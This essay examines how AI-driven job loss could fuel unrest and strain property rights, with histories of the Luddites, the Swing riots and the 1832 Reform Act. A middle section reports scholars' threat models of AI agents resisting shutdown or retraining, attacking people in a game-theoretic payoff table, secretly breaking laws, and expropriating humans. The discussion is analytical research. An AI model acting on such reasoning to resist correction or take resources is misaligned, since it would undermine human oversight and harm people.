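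Peter Turchin's theory of elite overproduction holds that a society becomes unstable when it has many more ambitious, educated people than elite positions for them, because some of those left out will organise the discontent of everyone else. AI could have this effect by removing positions, even if the number of graduates did not rise. If 120 people are qualified for 100 posts, 20 miss out. If AI eliminates 20 of those posts, the number who miss out doubles to 40.

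Turchin multiplies popular hardship, competition among elites and the state's financial distress to produce a single index. If each rises by half, the index more than triples. Fast AI change could plausibly increase all three, but multiplying them is an assumption about how they interact. In 2010, Turchin forecast that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the following decade. Later events fit this forecast, but it was so broad that many other events would have fit it too.

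Displaced graduates also differ in what they want. A junior lawyer who wanted an interesting job may settle for a dull one, while one who wanted power may look for another way to get it. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that either may be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines. But the skills that help them organise would also help them bargain or lobby instead of fighting.

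### A riot of 100 and a riot of one

Even a complete account of who is angry and who is organised might not predict what a crowd will do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explains why by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he will join. The threshold reflects his anger, his fear of arrest and anything else that makes joining more or less attractive to him.

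In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

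If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and can see only one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

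The general rule is that the share rioting in the next period, r(t + 1), equals the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than the present share:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here F(x) is the proportion of the crowd with a threshold of x or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, where r is the proportion already rioting. Sudden jumps also occur with more realistic patterns of thresholds, such as a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4 per cent of the crowd, but at 12.5 it spreads to nearly everybody. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people with low thresholds.

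Timur Kuran adds that people hide their thresholds. Under a repressive government they praise what they privately hate, which he calls preference falsification, so each opponent underestimates how many others there are. Kuran (1991) cites a survey of East Germans after the 1989 revolution in which 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though their own behaviour had decided the outcome. When a few protesters go unpunished, others reveal their views, which makes it safer for still more to do so.

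In a democracy, people can complain about AI without much risk, so forecasters need to worry less about hidden dislike of the technology. But people may still hide their willingness to use or excuse force. In an Emerson College poll taken after the health insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable, which few observers would have guessed beforehand. Very few of those respondents will ever hurt anyone, however, and forecasters cannot tell from a poll which ones will.

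In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in simulations that riots can be easier to forecast when people sometimes act on impulse. They simulated crowds of 100 at the point where Granovetter's model is least predictable. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everybody and the rest failed. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average, all the riots spread, because somebody eventually joined in on impulse wherever a gap between thresholds would have stopped the riot.

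Groups of ten stayed unpredictable, but groups of 1,000 mobilised fully in less than half the time that groups of 100 needed. In a large population, then, the outcome depends less on whether one troublemaker is missing than on the general level of anger. Macy and Evtushenko also found a range of cases in which too few people were willing to start a riot, but a chance act sometimes set one off. In these cases, impulsive behaviour made large riots more likely and less predictable.

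Neither model accounts for police learning, organisers persuading people, or people seeing only what their friends and neighbours do. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, is sceptical of how readily commentators on the Arab Spring used such models, which can make almost any uprising look explicable afterwards. Despite these objections, the models' basic warning still holds that a quiet year is weak evidence that AI has caused no dangerous anger, and that a single attack is weak evidence of wide support for violence.

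A sensible forecaster would therefore give a wide range and state what would change it. They might estimate the chance of serious unrest if unemployment doubled within two years and benefits ran out, without naming a date. Survey researchers would help more by asking people what they would do after seeing others act, as well as how angry they are. Forecasters can probably identify which countries and groups are at risk more reliably than they can predict which incident will spread.

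### Who gets the blame

Angry people need someone to blame, and AI may make that person hard to identify. Writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI creates an accountability gap because it causes serious harm through long chains of technical and institutional decisions, without any one person clearly deciding to cause it. An algorithm may refuse a benefits claim because of design choices its programmers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant. A company may automate a department without any manager singling out the worker who loses her job.

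In his account, the anger moves to whatever people can see and reach, such as executives, researchers, data centres and the power supplies that serve them. If executives hire bodyguards, attackers may turn to researchers on open campuses or to local councillors who approved a data centre. Councillors usually have no protection, and their addresses are easy to find. The targets of the April 2026 attacks fit this argument, though the attacks also prompted part of it.

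Speed makes matters worse, an effect Veilleux-Lepage calls the tempo problem. Courts, regulators and welfare systems turn grievances into claims that somebody can settle, but they adapt over years or decades. If harm arrives faster, people conclude, often correctly, that peaceful routes to redress are closed. He considers this perception the most consistent precondition for grievance to escalate into violence. If he is right, clear lines of responsibility and usable appeals would reduce the risk of attacks as well as being fairer.

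The framework is untested. Veilleux-Lepage describes it as a set of categories drawn from historical analogies and early cases, mostly in North America and western Europe, and does not claim to predict how much violence will occur. He also raises the objection that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, yet fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary but not sufficient, and that other processes of radicalisation determine which few people act. This is reasonable, but it means that grievance explains much less than those other processes do about who turns to violence.

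The theory's assumptions about blame are also questionable. Research on political violence, which Veilleux-Lepage cites, finds that discontent is more likely to become mobilisation when people can name a culprit. The lack of a culprit might therefore leave people confused and passive rather than lead them to attack a substitute. Dismissed workers may also find it easy to decide whom to blame, because the heads of AI companies have publicly predicted that their products will eliminate whole categories of jobs.

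People may also blame someone with no connection to AI. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, an opinion piece, suggests that many displaced workers will blame the government, immigrants or political opponents. Violence caused partly by AI would then look like ordinary political or ethnic violence, and a count of attacks on data centres would not include it.

### Resistance or resignation

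Some researchers expect AI to weaken people's control over society so gradually that no single crisis occurs. In two such scenarios, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, the harms reinforce one another while the public remains mostly passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both for leaving out how people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke opposing movements. For example, anti-AI radicals might face a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

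The critique also suggests that expectations alone could set off the conflict. If enough people believe that overwhelming AI is about to arrive, they may act first, and their actions could delay, redirect or prevent it. This resembles the result in bargaining theory that a side expecting to grow weaker may fight early. The paper shows that public passivity is an assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is wrong. Its historical parallels are loose, as it acknowledges, and it does not specify the conditions under which resistance would become decisive.

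The best-known evidence for passivity comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed in the slump. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied it in 1931–32, when about three quarters of its families were living on unemployment relief. Political organisations had lost members, and loans from the workers' library had fallen by about half even though it had stopped charging for them. The researchers had expected that people with so much free time might read more or take up politics. They described most families as resigned, meaning that they still ran their households but had stopped planning or hoping for much.

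The poorest families were the least rebellious. Among those the team studied closely, the families it called unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the apathetic ones averaged 19. A theory in which deeper deprivation produces more anger would predict the opposite. Gurr's version can partly explain this, since people who lower their expectations narrow the gap between what they expect and what they get. Resource mobilisation theory explains it more easily, because the village's organisations decayed along with its income.

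Marienthal was one village, and its people had fewer reasons to feel cheated than people who lose work in an AI boom might have. Nearly everyone lost their work at the same time, the mill failed in a general depression, and no neighbours were getting rich from machines that had replaced them. Marienthal was apathetic, but Austria still saw political violence. In February 1934 Social Democrats fought government forces in Vienna and other towns, though the fighters came largely from a party militia that had existed for a decade.

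The most dangerous period may therefore come early, when people have just lost their jobs or expect to lose them, and still have savings, colleagues and hopes for something better. If AI eliminated an occupation over two years rather than twenty, most of its workers would reach this stage together instead of a few at a time.

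## Whether property law would survive AI owners, AI-backed states and AI agents

Wages give people a stake in property they don't own. A factory worker may resent the owner, but he loses his job if a mob burns the factory. If AI takes over his job, he no longer has that reason for restraint, and the owner no longer needs him. AI systems that one day act on their own behalf might not need the worker or the owner.

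### Voters with nothing to sell

Seizing productive property usually hurts the people who seize it. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds, according to *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with a writer who works for a supplier of the AI laboratories. The civil war must have caused some of the decline, but workers still had a practical reason to want secure property back.

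Someone who lives on a state payment has no wage to lose, and the risk of losing a share of future taxes on AI profits may be too distant to hold them back. Suppose AI firms earn 100 a year and pay 30 of it in tax, and the tax grows by 5 per cent a year. If voters nationalise the firms, they get the full 100 in the first year, but investment stops and the income shrinks by a fifth each year. The total collected in tax would not exceed the total gained from nationalisation until the twelfth year. A voter with savings might wait that long, but one who is behind with the rent probably would not.

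Nationalisation could also fail to capture the model, because the owners can send a copy abroad as a file even if the government seizes the data centre. Their threat to leave may protect them from voters better than the police could, but it also gives voters a reason to act before the owners move. If voting fails, copies held abroad leave less for a revolt to win. This relaxes the revolution constraint, so the owners can keep more without provoking a revolt.

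### Governments that no longer need their people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect schools and hospitals because they don't depend on a healthy, educated workforce, and Drago and Laine expect AI to put many more governments and companies in that position. If a state got most of its revenue from ten AI firms instead of from wages, it would depend less on people working and would mainly have to please those firms.

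This is part of what Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. *Position*, a conference version of the argument, adds that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which might make it harder for people to organise against them.

People could lose what they have without anyone repealing property law. A city could force homeowners to sell to make way for data centres, at prices its own software sets. State payments could rise more slowly than rents. A household could keep all its legal rights and still be unable to afford a case against an opponent with a thousand automated lawyers. All of this could happen without violence, so an absence of violence would be poor evidence that property was safe.

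The comparison with oil is open to doubt. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Voters may therefore be safer if, while the state still needs them, they secure a claim on AI profits.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats these scenarios as much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power, and argues that they still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended. People with trustworthy AI advisers would presumably learn that they were losing control, and could object. But people who own no AI would get little help from AIs that faithfully serve their owners.

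*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that public resistance might interrupt the process. But sabotage works only if the police fail to stop it, and a moratorium requires a government that still responds to public pressure.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on whether AI helps police prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these by quarter and prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with security agencies' contracts for facial-recognition AI. They compared each prefecture with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes.

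When unrest rose by one standard deviation (roughly 18 extra incidents), agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the following quarter, which is less than one extra contract on average. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and rose much more just after it, which makes it less likely that these places would have bought more AI anyway.

The researchers also checked this using local weather, which affects whether people join in when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Unrest that they could attribute to the weather had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

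It was harder to test whether the technology worked, because police buy AI where they expect unrest, and a simple comparison could make the AI seem to cause it. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest similar weather produced in different prefectures. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where security agencies already had more AI. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect calmer conditions in more modern places.

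Agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This fits the prediction that AI will make repression cheaper and reduce a government's dependence on people willing to police their neighbours.

The contracts also strengthened the industry. Within two years of its first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a regime with a lasting need for AI may find it easier to promise not to seize the firms that make it. Property could then be secure only for the companies that the police rely on.

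The study covers one technology in one autocracy, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. Their measure of unrest includes peaceful protest, so some of the decline reflects people's reduced ability to complain. Beraja and Yuchtman cite findings that autocracies and weak democracies import Chinese surveillance systems in years of domestic unrest. The governments most afraid of revolt have the least reason to refuse the technology, but democracies can refuse it, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it banned police from using facial recognition.

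### Why people and AI agents might fight

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Under present law, it is its owner's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if such agents became as capable as people but had somewhat different goals. Their argument does not depend on the agents being conscious. Here, saying an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring it about.

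The owner would have good reason to switch off or retrain such an agent. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, a replacement with 80 per cent overlap would serve the owner much better. The agent cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off or retrained, so it has reason to resist, and any resistance gives the owner more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the people's payoff first.

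| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| People attack | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 6 by attacking and 5 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had stayed peaceful.

Legal threats do little to change this, because the AI already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help, since people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI grew more capable. People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other either, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. But they could make small bargains, such as people giving an AI computing time in return for a cancer drug. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose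 giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

Many small bargains can add up to a strong reason to stay peaceful. Let G be each side's total future gain from trade, which it receives on top of the 5 if both stay peaceful. Peace is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other's chance of staying peaceful is above 1/G. That chance must be above 25 per cent if G is 4, and above 50 per cent if G is 2. If G is below 1, peace is never the better choice. Even a large G does not guarantee peace, because a side that is sure it will be attacked still does better by attacking.

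G may shrink as AI overtakes people at more kinds of work. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to delay this. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or clean 10 filters in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or clean 2 filters. The AI gives up 100 designs for every filter it cleans, so both gain if it gives a person 10 designs to clean one instead. But people also need land and energy. If an AI could use those to produce more than it gets from trading with people, it would do better to take the land and energy.

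Supporters of AI rights add that the first AIs with unwelcome goals will probably be too weak to seize power. An AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has to hide them or escape, but one that could earn and spend money might pursue them openly. Critics reply that whatever the legal limits are, some AIs would gain by secretly breaking them. An AI that could double its wealth through a crime, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, would on average end up with 1.2 times what it had. A court could confiscate what an AI owns, but in this example the chance of being caught would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the crime.

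### The fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi thinks that AIs might respect human property even if people did no useful work. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution, and they would easily win a war. But owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and many would stop working and investing. Assadi expects AIs that own property to see the same danger in expropriating humans.

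Suppose AIs own 95 per cent of all wealth and humans own 5 per cent. Taking the human share would raise the AIs' share to 100 per cent, but it would not be worthwhile if it added more than 5 percentage points to each AI's risk of later losing everything. If humans still owned 40 per cent, the added risk would have to exceed 40 points to deter the AIs, so on this reasoning people are safer from expropriation when they own a smaller share of wealth.

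Daniel Filan, who interviews Assadi for AXRP, doubts that the AIs would feel threatened, because they could agree to take property only from owners who produce nothing, and every AI with a job would then feel safe. Assadi answers that each AI will eventually become obsolete and live on its savings, as the humans do. Even AIs that never became obsolete might hold back from taking property if weaker ones would respond by striking or demanding higher pay.

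Filan points out that the stronger AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' computers, which gives them a motive for conquest that human armies lack. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers before they were captured. His argument that AIs would protect property because they expect to become obsolete and live off their savings is more persuasive, but it depends on AI continuing to improve and on old AIs caring what happens to their savings. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that could upgrade itself indefinitely, since that AI wouldn't become obsolete.

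Companies would also need a reason to build AIs that keep their earnings. If an AI costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion over its life, a company entitled to 10 per cent of those earnings loses $700 million, while one entitled to 40 per cent makes $200 million. Assadi suggests letting companies keep a share, and adds that they would try harder to build AIs that willingly repaid them. Filan replies that a company able to do that could probably make its AIs do whatever else it wanted, so people would have less need for the protection that AI property rights are supposed to give.

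Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI overtakes everybody else, because that AI would not need anyone's trust. This could happen if AI rapidly improved its own software. In the model he uses, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Estimates of r from past data are very noisy. Assadi puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because AI developers would not have time to build many more chips while it was happening.

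A group of AIs that coordinated perfectly would be just as dangerous. They might coordinate by reading one another's code or by jointly building a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements. Assadi thinks neural networks are too opaque for code-reading to work reliably, and that one party could hide a back door in the bot.

### Settlers and the people they dispossessed

A clear dividing line might be enough for AIs to exclude humans, even without perfect coordination, because each AI would know which side it was on. American settlers had such a line. They took native land while buying, mortgaging and inheriting land among themselves, and the seizures did not make them distrust their own deeds. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court made the line part of the same law that protected settlers' property, holding that native nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to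 private buyers.

Assadi questions whether the United States government gained from removing the Cherokees. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, and Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging them to take up more efficient farming, which needed less land, had worked well. After Andrew Jackson's government removed them, other native nations found American promises harder to believe, and the wars that followed were worse. Assadi blames the removal on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

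But settlers who got the land could profit even if the country as a whole did not. The Supreme Court upheld Cherokee sovereignty against Georgia in 1832, but the removal still went ahead. A property system can therefore survive while its courts fail to protect a whole class of owners.

Assadi gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far more sophisticated than he is, but it doesn't seize his stock, because both developed under the same law. AIs that spent years in organisations with people would be in a similar position to Amazon. A powerful, separate society of AIs that appeared suddenly would be more like the British settlers in Tasmania, the one case where Assadi thinks total expropriation plausibly made sense for those who carried it out. He concludes that property rights for AIs would do more good if AI arrived slowly.

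Sharing a legal system does not always protect people, however. The Nazi state took the property of German Jews, who had used the same courts as their neighbours for generations, and left most other owners secure. Many Germans bought the stolen property cheaply. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he considers an unlikely motive for AI. Even so, the case weakens his claim that owners will see an attack on one group as a threat to them all.

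Human violence could help draw the same kind of line. In the interview, Assadi says he is "not at all optimistic" about what AIs would do if people carried out a great deal of anti-AI terrorism. His argument depends on people being property owners like any other, and a campaign against AI would make people look like a hostile group. A violent backlash could therefore remove a protection that people might need decades later.

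### Losing property by lawful means

AIs could also leave property law in place and change what it permits. If each AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. Withholding the vote would avoid that problem, but wealth buys influence without one. A court might uphold a tax that each year took all the returns on human holdings plus 5 per cent of the holdings themselves, which would halve them in about fourteen years.

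Some people who favour giving AIs a stake in the legal system expect AIs to support people through taxes, much as workers support pensioners. Well-paid Americans pay perhaps a fifth of their income to support the old, mainly because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse for them. AIs might accept a moderate tax for the same reason, though not one of 99 per cent.

The comparison leaves out much of what makes pensions secure. Pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to become pensioners themselves, but an AI will not become human. People would also have to keep control of the state after they had stopped producing most of its income, which Europe's aristocrats did not manage for long.

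### Property that nobody has defined

Both the settlers and the AI companies took things that others used but did not clearly own. Beraja and Yuchtman describe the lawsuits that followed when companies trained AI on online content. The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, and OpenAI answered that American law allows "fair use" of published material. Getty Images sued Stability AI over its photographs. Beraja and Yuchtman think the companies are counting on courts to approve what they have already done.

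Similar disputes could arise over city streets. Delivery robots compete with pedestrians for the pavement, and Beraja and Yuchtman suggest that companies might lease parts of it. Pedestrians would then lose space they had always used, and they could not demand compensation because they never owned it.

Most of these conflicts have gone through courts and regulators, and some claimants have won money. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. AI companies also have a reason to want clearer rules, because rivals can train on the output of their models. OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to stop competitors from doing this.

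Courts are most useful to people who can prove a particular loss, as a newspaper can by showing a judge its article next to the copy. A copywriter may have no case even if she has lost her whole income because her clients switched to software trained on millions of people's work, including hers.

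## Machine-breaking and political reform in England, 1811–1832

The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire believed that a charter from Charles II allowed only stockings knitted in one piece, and that it let the trade destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. When they began breaking frames in 1811, they could therefore claim to be enforcing rules that the authorities had neglected. A copywriter who loses her clients to AI may have no similar law to appeal to.

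### What the Luddites wanted

Most of these knitters worked in villages on frames they rented by the week, and they owed the rent even when they had no work. Merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) traces the trouble to falling piece rates, an oversupply of knitters and the use of wide frames. A wide frame produced flat cloth, which people with little training could cut and sew into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for other goods and objected only to this use.

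War made their position worse. Britain's blockade of Napoleon's ports led the United States to close its own ports to British ships, so sales fell. Bad harvests in 1810 and 1811 also raised food prices.

The first protests did no lasting damage. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wire, a vital part, from offending frames and left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. When that failed, a crowd demonstrated in Nottingham on 11 March 1811 and broke 50 or 60 frames at Arnold the same night. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old rates, which kept things fairly quiet until the autumn.

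When attacks resumed, threatening letters carried the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had flattened a stocking frame with a hammer. His followers chose their targets carefully. In November they forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell, even though gunfire had killed one of them. They smashed his wide frames and furniture but left his standard frames alone.

The knitters also kept negotiating. Some hosiers agreed to pay more, and the knitters published the names of those firms, which implied that their property was now safe. But the agreements did not bind the rest of the trade, and hosiers who went on paying less could undersell the firms that had signed. The agreements collapsed and the attacks began again. Many hosiers might have kept paying more if all their competitors had too, but only a law could have guaranteed that.

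In Yorkshire the conflict was more directly about machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and the shearing frame threatened to eliminate their trade. From February 1812 armed groups with blackened faces attacked workshops around Huddersfield. Except in the largest mills, they had destroyed most of the frames by early April or frightened the owners into dismantling them. They then attacked the large mills, but soldiers helped drive them off at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. After that defeat, croppers murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, and the Luddites turned to raiding houses for weapons.

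### Petitions, troops and the gallows

Textile workers had already tried peaceful appeals. In 1809 Parliament repealed a law that barred the woollen trades from hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. Griffin reports that a later petition, said to carry more than 130,000 signatures, won the weavers no meaningful help. In 1812 the Nottinghamshire knitters petitioned and lobbied for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Continuing disorder in the county had strengthened the hosiers' case against it, so here violence probably made reform harder to win.

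By then the government had already turned to force. It sent about 13,000 troops, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from fourteen years' transportation to death. Before the change, Nottingham's town clerk warned that his informants would stop helping if their evidence might get someone hanged. A harsher penalty can therefore make conviction less likely. Randall considers the law useless for prosecuting Luddites but thinks that it and the extra troops changed the atmosphere in the Midlands.

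Yorkshire's courts had other capital charges available. In January 1813 the authorities hanged three men for Horsfall's murder, and Executed Today's *1813* recounts that they then hanged 14 more Luddites on a single day. The main wave of attacks had ended by December 1812. EBSCO attributes this to better trade as well as repression, so it is hard to say how much the troops and hangings achieved. Scattered attacks continued until 1816.

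### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Luddites belonged to several trades and objected to different machines, so the effect of the technology is difficult to separate from the effects of hunger and war. The Swing riots of 1830 allow a better test because one machine had spread unevenly across thousands of rural parishes.

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. Men did it by hand with a flail until the threshing machine arrived. Horse-powered machines multiplied output per worker by about five, and water-powered machines by about ten. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different.

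The riots began in Kent in August 1830. Labourers burned haystacks, demanded money and wrecked machines, and they signed many of their threatening letters as the mythical Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually suppressed the rising. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19.

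*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farm sales, and added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture. They compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. About 26 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, against 14 per cent of those without. After adjusting for population, distance from the first riots and other differences, they found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the average parish had 0.31.

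This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, a variable that affects where machines go but should not affect riots in any other way. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes with more clay should thus have had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how inclined their labourers were to riot.

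Compared with a parish without heavy soil, an otherwise similar parish with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. It implies that the roughly 600 machines recorded in the sample caused about 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The estimate is probably inflated because the sources missed most machines. Advertisements had mentioned a threshing machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them. If the records captured one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, but the result is more plausible and still large.

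The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is stronger than the estimate of how much they contributed. Parishes with different soils had similar populations, occupations and spending on poor relief, and soil did not predict unrest before 1830. Wheat farming might still have caused resentment in other ways, such as through seasonal hiring. Caprettini and Voth also lacked enough data to adjust for Irish immigration or for discontent with the Poor Laws, England's early system of parish relief.

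The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method did not work well in the smaller samples and they used simple comparisons instead.

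Voth told the American Economic Association that the lack of a robust welfare system made conflict inevitable. The study suggests that a laid-off worker is less likely to riot if he has another job to go to or some income besides his wage, but it doesn't test Voth's claim directly because it never compares riots under more and less generous relief. AI that replaced people in many occupations at once would leave laid-off workers without other jobs to go to, much as if every parish were far from a factory town.

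Threshing machines were not enough to cause riots by themselves. About three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riots. Griffin notes that in many places farmers had used the machines for decades before anyone attacked them. A poor harvest added to the distress in 1830, and the unrest spread from village to village along the roads, which is consistent with Granovetter's threshold model.

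By 1830, the threshing machine was 44 years old. Andrew Meikle had invented it in 1786, and it spread slowly until about 1810. When a technology spreads gradually across a country, the people affected can still lose work suddenly, because a labourer could lose his winter work in the year his employer bought a machine. A plan for staged AI deployment would have to consider how fast jobs disappear in each town and occupation as well as in the whole economy.

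### Frightened voters and the Reform Act

The rioters wanted work and higher wages, and few asked for the vote, but their violence seems to have helped other people get it. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830, and in many constituencies a landowner or other patron effectively chose the Members of Parliament. Growing cities such as Manchester had no MPs of their own. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office in November 1830, when the riots were at their peak. Their reform bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and they called an election to get a larger majority.

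Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used the 1831 election to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extend the vote to prevent a revolution. Nearly all the riots took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and asked whether the Whigs and their Radical allies did better where there had been more riots, after accounting for how each constituency had voted before.

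The reformers' average share of seats per constituency rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Three methods gave different estimates of how much the riots contributed.

| Method | Estimated effect on the reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Comparison that adjusts for past votes and local conditions | 0.47 percentage points for each nearby riot |
| Matching similar constituencies with and without more than one riot | About 14 points where there was more than one riot |
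| Using travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, as an instrument | About 2.5 points for each nearby riot |

The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby. On the first estimate, these riots added about 4.5 points, or a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck put it at about half. With matching, the riots account for roughly three quarters of the rise. The third method implies that they added 24 points, so the reformers would have lost ground without them. This estimate is valid only if distance from Sevenoaks affected votes solely through the riots. When Aidt and Franck also adjusted for latitude and longitude, distance predicted the riots too weakly to estimate the size of the effect reliably, although a test designed for that problem still found an effect.

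Other checks suggest that the effect was real, though its size is uncertain. Riots in 1830–31 did not predict how the same places had voted in 1826 or 1830, before the unrest reached them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which is consistent with voters reacting to what they saw themselves. Aidt and Franck also considered whether voters were rewarding the Whigs for suppressing the riots, but adjusting for the severity of local sentences barely changed the result.

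Rural riots seem to have had less influence on the politicians already in Parliament. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the vote that the Reform Bill survived by a majority of one. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important influences on how MPs voted. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence did not.

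The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and crowds then burned Nottingham Castle and parts of Bristol. After more unrest in May 1832, the King promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and it became law in June. Aidt and Franck's election study covers one of the five points at which they think reform could have failed. It cannot explain why the Whigs wanted reform. Aidt and Franck believe that Parliament would eventually have been reformed without the riots, but not in 1832.

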